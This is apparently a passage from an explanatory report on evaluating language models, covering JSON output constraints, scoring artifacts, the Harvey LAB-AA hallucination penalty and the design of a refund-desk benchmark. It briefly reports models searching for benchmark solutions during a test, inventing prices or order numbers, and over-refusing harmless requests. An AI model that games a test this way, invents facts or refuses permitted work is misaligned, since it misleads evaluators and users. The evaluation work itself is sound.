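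The proof is sound but covers less than it might seem to. It counts a right answer in the wrong form, such as "fifty-nine", as an error, so by definition blocking that form can't do harm. It also assumes the reasoning stays fixed. When a model has to reason inside the JSON, the constraint can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the constraint could then either help or hurt.

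In the experiments, constraining which answers are possible helped more reliably than constraining the form of the output. On the last-letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON left its score at 53.6%, but also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then written "oya" as its answer, and the four-letter rule restored the missing letter. Chethan's list of permitted station identifiers worked in a similar way.

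Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped a little, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies support letting a model reason before it produces the final format, although the benefit varies. In the October study, with every constraint switched on, Llama 3 8B solved 2% of the last-letter puzzles when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned freely first, but Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON. Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also agree that the format requested in the prompt usually matters more than whether software enforces it.

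The studies conflict on whether enforcing a format itself does harm. Lee and colleagues found a small average loss, Ray found a large loss in some small models, and Nguyen and colleagues found that results were almost always as good or better with enforcement.

Much of this conflict comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even if the JSON was malformed, so repairing the format couldn't raise a score. Nguyen and colleagues gave credit only if a strict parser could read the reply, and they rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a code fence (the marks that set off code in a chat window). Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths rose from 0% to 86.7% under enforcement, but we can infer almost nothing about its arithmetic from that gain, because only 0.2% of its unenforced replies had passed the parser.

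In Ray's arithmetic results, whether enforcing the format appears to help or hurt depends on whether malformed replies with the right answer count as correct. If they do, enforcement lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3%, but if only valid replies count, it raised accuracy from 3.3% to 5.3%.

Scoring can't explain the calendar test result, because every record was valid. Verma's 25-point loss for Llama is also hard to dismiss, although it comes from a single task. Enforcing a format probably harms some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

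For a task like the shop's, the effect may be small. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared asking for JSON with enforcing it in assistants that take customers' orders. Across four open models, enforcement changed the share of orders with the right meaning by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points, and most of these differences could be chance. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on competition maths, where the score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, but the test had only 133 problems and the difference was not statistically clear.

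### What a fair comparison needs

The prompts should ask for the same content and differ only in form. If the JSON prompt asks for the known values, the working and a check, the free-text prompt should ask for them too. Fan included such a control for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model solved 88.7% of the hard maths problems with a short prompt, 80.7% with detailed instructions in prose, and 52.5% with equally detailed instructions in JSON. Eight of the 36 percentage points lost therefore came from the longer instructions.

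Both versions also need a token limit high enough for the model to reason and then answer. Haiku's JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit 49% of the time, and increasing the limit to 8,192 raised its score from 52.5% to 84.0%. In a first run by Verma, the free-text version had this problem instead. Qwen3-8B got only 27.2% of the problems right because its hidden reasoning used up the tokens before it reached an answer. The error was easy to spot because the usual score is about 92%, but a smaller drop might have been mistaken for an effect of the format.

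Testers should use the same parser for every format and check that it reads them all equally well. Kurt scored one set of recorded free-text replies and got an accuracy of 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on the parser. Lee and colleagues first used a program that rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10", and such rejections were more common in structured replies. When they switched to a judge model, the average loss on maths from requiring a format fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

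A test should count format failures and wrong answers separately, as in the table of Ray's results, because asking the model to try again fixes only the format failures. In the 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku's score on school maths fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. About 60% of its JSON replies to these problems failed to parse, so much of the fall may be due to format failures rather than wrong answers.

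The shop should also run the free-text version twice to see how many answers change when the prompt stays the same. Lee and colleagues found that 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, even though the average loss was only four points. But they ran each question only once per condition, with settings that make a model's output vary, so some of those answers would have changed anyway.

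## How could one benchmark test all three?

To compare two models for its refund desk, the shop would have to combine results from separate tests of invented facts, tool calls and structured output, each with its own prompts, scoring and list of models. A benchmark that tested all three in one task would be more useful. But a new benchmark changes little if developers ignore it, so the designer also has to consider changing the benchmarks developers already compete on.

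### Add a test or change the scoring?

Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the scoring of existing benchmarks by adding confidence targets. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on reward guessing, so a model that guessed less might do better on a new hallucination test but would do worse on many others. By contrast, they say one test is enough to stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores elsewhere.

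Their argument is weaker for structured output. Copying the right price into a record doesn't lower a model's score on other benchmarks, so a separate test of field values might be enough to get developers to improve their models. Asking for a missing order number is more like admitting ignorance, because a model may lose points for it on a benchmark with instructions to make reasonable assumptions.

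New scoring also can't reveal a failure that the tasks give a model no chance to make. A confidence target allows for an answer or an "I don't know", but a model given an incomplete refund request should ask for the missing details. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out asking questions and hedging. Some wrong attempts also do little harm. If a project's own tests catch a faulty software patch, for example, a heavy penalty for failure would make the model attempt too little.

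Finally, the people who run a leaderboard have to agree to a change that makes their old scores incomparable with the new ones. Some have, including Artificial Analysis (2026). The version of its Intelligence Index published in June gave 8% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4% to avoiding hallucination. The weights are now 10% and 5%, so accuracy still counts twice as much as avoiding hallucination.

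It makes sense both to write tasks that give models a chance to fail and to add those tasks to benchmarks that developers already watch. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA shows how a change in scoring can work in practice.

### A legal benchmark with a hallucination check

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026. Each task gives the model a closed set of documents from a client's case, and Harvey grades the work with expert rubrics. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task in which the model reviews the papers for a fictional 458-million-dollar takeover and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues in the documents, and the memo must meet all 57 to pass.

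*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), in which Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the benchmark in July, reports that Claude Fable 5 led with 93.6% of criteria met but only 14.2% of tasks fully correct. A task could count as fully correct and still contain an invented clause if no criterion covered that clause.

Version 1.1 closes that gap. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. The new version checks every document a model produces against the source files. Three judge models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) also grade it against the rubric. If $a_t$ is the share of judges who find that task $t$ meets every criterion, and $h_t$ is 1 if the work contains a material hallucination and 0 otherwise, the score over $T$ tasks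 is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(1-h_t)$$

A memo that satisfies two of the three judges earns two thirds of a point. With one material hallucination it earns nothing.

A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A minor one is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation and doesn't lower the score. A memo that invented a supplier's right to block the takeover would therefore get zero, while one that misspelled the supplier's street might not. Telling them apart takes judgement, since a wrong date could be harmless in a background paragraph but material in a list of deadlines. Artificial Analysis reports that the judges showed little favouritism toward their own companies' models, but that doesn't establish that they classify errors as a lawyer would.

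These are some of the results on the 120 private tasks:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark meets the most criteria of these models but ranks below GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes far fewer material errors. If hallucinations fell on tasks at random, an average of 1.68 per task would leave only $e^{-1.68}$, or 19%, of Muse Spark's tasks free of them, compared with 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real errors probably cluster, so the share for Muse Spark may be higher. The leaderboard doesn't list scores without the hallucination check, so the exact effect of the check is unclear. The gap between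 the two models is also only about five tasks, which could be due to chance.

Harvey's document sets contain the materials each task needs. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model adds false statements to its work, but barely tests what the model does when a tool or a necessary detail is missing.

### Twelve versions of one refund request

A benchmark for the refund desk could start from a single request with a known answer: "The blender from order 48213 arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" The shop owes a refund of 59 dollars, and the model can find this out with `get_order`. The tester then varies three conditions:

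- the tool works, is absent, or fails
- the request is complete or leaves out the order number
- the model replies in free text or fills in a record with a strict schema

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. The order, the refund policy and the rest of the wording stay the same, so the tester can trace a difference between two versions to the condition that changed. Each run ends with the model's first reply or record.

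| Tool | Order number | Right reply in free text | Right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Given | Looks up the order and agrees to refund 59 dollars | Every field filled |
| Works | Missing | Asks for the number without calling the tool | Status "need order number", other fields empty |
| Absent | Given | Explains that it can't look up orders | Status "lookup unavailable", order number filled, the rest empty |
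| Absent | Missing | Explains that it can't look up orders | Status "lookup unavailable", other fields empty |
| Fails | Given | Calls the tool, then reports that the lookup failed | Status "lookup unavailable", order number filled, the rest empty |
| Fails | Missing | Asks for the number without calling the tool | Status "need order number", other fields empty |

When the tool is absent and the number is missing, asking for the number seems careful but wastes the customer's time, because the assistant couldn't use it. When the tool is broken and the number is missing, a well-behaved model never encounters the fault. That version is useful only for testing what a model does after it guesses a number and the guess fails.

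The schema has to let the model leave a field empty:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "status": {"enum": ["decided", "need_order_number",
                       "lookup_unavailable"]},
   "order_id": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "refund": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]},
   "amount": {"type": ["number", "null"]}},
 "required": ["status", "order_id", "refund", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
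```

Without the `null` options, the test would measure a mistake by the shop's developers. The list of statuses also makes declining an explicit option, so the free-text prompt should mention the same statuses.

In half of the failing runs, the tool should return "ok" with the price blacked out, because that kind of failure caused the most trouble in the tests by Sethi and colleagues.

Why run all twelve versions instead of changing one condition at a time? Suppose a model makes unsupported claims at these (invented) rates when the order number is given:

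| | Free text | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works | 1% | 1% |
| Tool fails | 2% | 12% |

The serious problem appears only when the tool fails and the model also has to fill in a record. A tester who started with a working tool and free text, then changed only the tool or only the format, would see no rate above 2% and miss the problem.

### Four scores for each run

*Task success* records whether the run ended correctly, which could mean a refund, a question or a report that the lookup failed. Only two of the twelve versions should end with a refund decision, so a plain average would favour a model that rarely makes one. The tester should report success on those two separately.

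*Unsupported claims* is the share of runs in which the model states something that neither the customer's message nor the tool's output supports. A program can check prices and dates, but other claims in free text need a person or a judge model, whose errors the tester then has to measure.

Measuring *call decisions* requires two rates: how often the model calls the tool when it should, and how often it calls when it shouldn't. If a model guesses an order number, pulls up a stranger's toaster order, and then asks for the right number, it still gets credit for task success, but the guessed call counts as a failure under call decisions.

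*Field values* applies only to the records. Fields that should hold a value and fields that should be empty need separate scores, because otherwise a model could score well by leaving most fields empty.

### A profile or a total?

Many readers will want a single number instead of four results per model. The example below uses two imaginary models, with scores out of 100, where higher is better. Each score combines its parts to keep the example short.

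| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 92 | 84 |
| Runs without an unsupported claim | 80 | 96 |
| Right call decisions | 85 | 90 |
| Right field values | 95 | 88 |

A shop that cares mostly about finished work might give these scores weights of 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%. Model A then wins by 91.0 to 87.0. A shop that fears false promises to customers might choose 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, and Model B wins by 91.6 to 84.9. With equal weights, B leads by 89.5 to 88.0. In general, if $w_s$, $w_u$, $w_c$ and $w_f$ are the weights in the order of the table, A's lead is

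$$8w_s - 16w_u - 5w_c + 7w_f$$

Neither model changes, so the ranking depends entirely on what the person choosing the weights cares about. The total also doesn't show that model A makes an unsupported claim in one run out of five.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* deals with this by giving each profession its own index. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to office tasks that models carry out with tools and 25% to business knowledge. The weights reflect how often each ability comes up in that field. This is more sensible than a universal total, but it can give too little weight to rare errors that do serious harm. A refund to the wrong customer may be rare and still do more harm than a hundred clumsy replies.

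A rule like Harvey LAB-AA's avoids some of the problem, because good work elsewhere can't make up for a serious falsehood. If a run counted only when it succeeded and contained no unsupported claim, Model A could score at most 80, since a fifth of its runs contain one. Model B would score at least 80, even if the 4% of its runs with unsupported claims all succeeded otherwise. So B would win or tie without anyone having to choose weights. A drawback of the rule is that a run with one false statement gets zero, the same as a run with ten.

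The benchmark should report all four scores and label any total with the use its weights suit. If developers mainly compete on headline numbers, as Kalai and colleagues believe, dropping totals altogether would be a mistake.

### Do the four scores measure different things?

Reporting four scores is worthwhile only if readers learn more from them than from one. If every model ranked the same on all four, the shop could look at any one of them. Averaging several tests doesn't show whether separate scores are useful. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers have to state how the abilities should relate to one another and then check the data.

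Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is labelled as measuring, such as reasoning or bias, then compared their rankings of the models using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If the labels are right, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more with each other than either does with the ranking from a knowledge benchmark.

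They also looked at individual answers. Using a simple form of item response theory, they tried to predict whether a model would get a question right in two ways. One gave each model a single underlying trait for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. They fitted both versions on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. This table shows how much separate traits improved the AUROC of the predictions (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect):

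| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal of harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal of harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate traits for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark helped no more than using them for two reasoning benchmarks, so the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't seem to refer to different abilities. Refusal and over-refusal were much easier to tell apart, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

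The paper treats refusal and over-refusal as distinct concepts, but a single readiness to refuse could also produce this pattern. It would raise a model's score on harmful requests and lower it on harmless ones, which the shared-trait model can't represent. Under either explanation, a tester needs both harmful and harmless requests. Tests of tool calls need a similar mix, so the refund benchmark has versions where the model should call a tool and versions where it shouldn't.

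Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than what their names suggest. Companies often report accuracy on BBQ as the only bias result for a new model, but that score correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. This is plausible because when the correct answer is "it can't be determined", a model can miss it through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

How a benchmark is graded can affect its model rankings more than its subject does. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict which benchmarks would rank models alike, a shared answer and scoring format had about twice the influence of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Benchmarks that use a judge model were especially alike. In the refund benchmark, a judge checks free text and a program checks records, so low agreement between the results for unsupported claims and field values could come from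 the different graders.

The twelve versions can help answer this because they test the same behaviour in both formats. After a failed lookup, a model should avoid inventing a price in free text and should leave the amount empty in a record. Across many models, how often they do one should correlate more strongly with how often they do the other than either does with how often they copy a known price correctly. If it doesn't, the format probably affects the scores more than the tendency to invent does.

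Scores on different tests can also look alike because stronger models do better on all of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning questions. In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of what the scores had in common, and it tracked the models' size. After allowing for size, Kearns found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One covered simple tasks such as counting objects, and another covered puzzles with several steps. The test harness always took a model's most probable option as its answer, so models could not abstain.

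Desai and colleagues don't adjust for general ability, which may explain part of the overlap between knowledge and reasoning. They also tested only single-turn tasks, and none of their eleven concepts is hallucination, tool use or structured output, so it is still unknown whether these three behaviours are statistically distinct. Comparing the refund benchmark with existing hallucination tests would help. But *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that such tests define the term differently, so weak agreement might only show that the benchmark and the tests count different things.

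### How many runs does a rare failure need?

Suppose a model completes 300 refund requests without inventing an order number. The shop can't conclude that it never will. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

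The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

If the tester spreads 300 runs evenly over the twelve versions, each version gets 25, and 25 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11%. Lowering that bound to 1% for every version takes 3,600 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the grader misses a third of the failures, 300 runs with no recorded failures support a bound of only 1.5%.

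Running the same request many times is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Thirty requests run ten times each also give 300 runs, but if a model's errors depend mostly on the wording of the request, those runs provide little more information than 30 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 10%.

### Easy questions, asked again

Repeated runs still reveal something a single run can't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each prompt several times.

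The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. On this measure, a family version of pass^k, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not consistently. The gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

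The test included a family of prompts only if the original prompt caused at least one error in a panel of five models and a failure would look absurd to a human reader, so these rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only refund desk might do better.

The method would suit the refund benchmark, though. The tester could write each request in four ways, for example with the order number at the start, at the end, in a quoted email or after a complaint about the courier. A model that handles three of these correctly and guesses on the fourth hasn't learned a dependable rule, even if its average score is high.

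### Where such a benchmark could mislead

A developer can train a model on the test's patterns. After enough refund requests with a missing order number, the model may always ask for one but still guess the dates when a customer books a hotel without giving them. Fresh order numbers don't prevent this, because the pattern stays the same. The tester could keep whole categories private, such as a type of business or a kind of tool failure, and compare a model's results on the private and published categories.

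Leaked answers cause a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their prompts and kept the rest private. A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test, so FrontierCode 2.0, a software benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, gives an attempt zero if a scanner finds the model searched for the solution.

Results also depend on the harness. Vals AI, which runs LAB with Harvey's harness, gives models six tools and three sets of instructions for producing office documents. It warns that its results aren't comparable with those from Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs. At launch, Artificial Analysis gave models one simple tool for running code and required the exact filename specified in the task. Harvey's harness accepted a near match, so a good memo with a slightly wrong filename could pass there but fail in LAB-AA.

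Even the prompt can change a ranking. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with those of the HELM leaderboard, which includes worked examples in its prompts. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. The comparison covered just three models, so both figures are rough, but the team left those four benchmarks out of its main analysis. Kelly and colleagues avoided tools altogether so that the harness couldn't affect their results. A test of tool use needs tools, but the tester can run it in two harnesses and report both results. The shop should also run the test in its own harness.

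The mix of cases in the test won't match the mix at the refund desk. In the invented example above, a model filling in records made unsupported claims in 1% of runs when the tool worked and 12% when it failed. With equal numbers of each, the test would report 6.5%. If the shop's database fails on 2% of requests, the rate to expect is

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 12\% \approx 1.2\%$$

The shop can do this calculation only if the benchmark publishes a result for each version.

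Real customers also write in ways no tester thought of, such as pasting in half a receipt, mixing up two orders or changing their minds halfway through. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can score consistently and still leave out part of what it should cover. The only good check is to grade a sample of live conversations with the same four scores. If the test predicts unsupported claims in 1.2% of conversations and the sample shows 5%, the shop can use the faulty conversations to see which cases to add.
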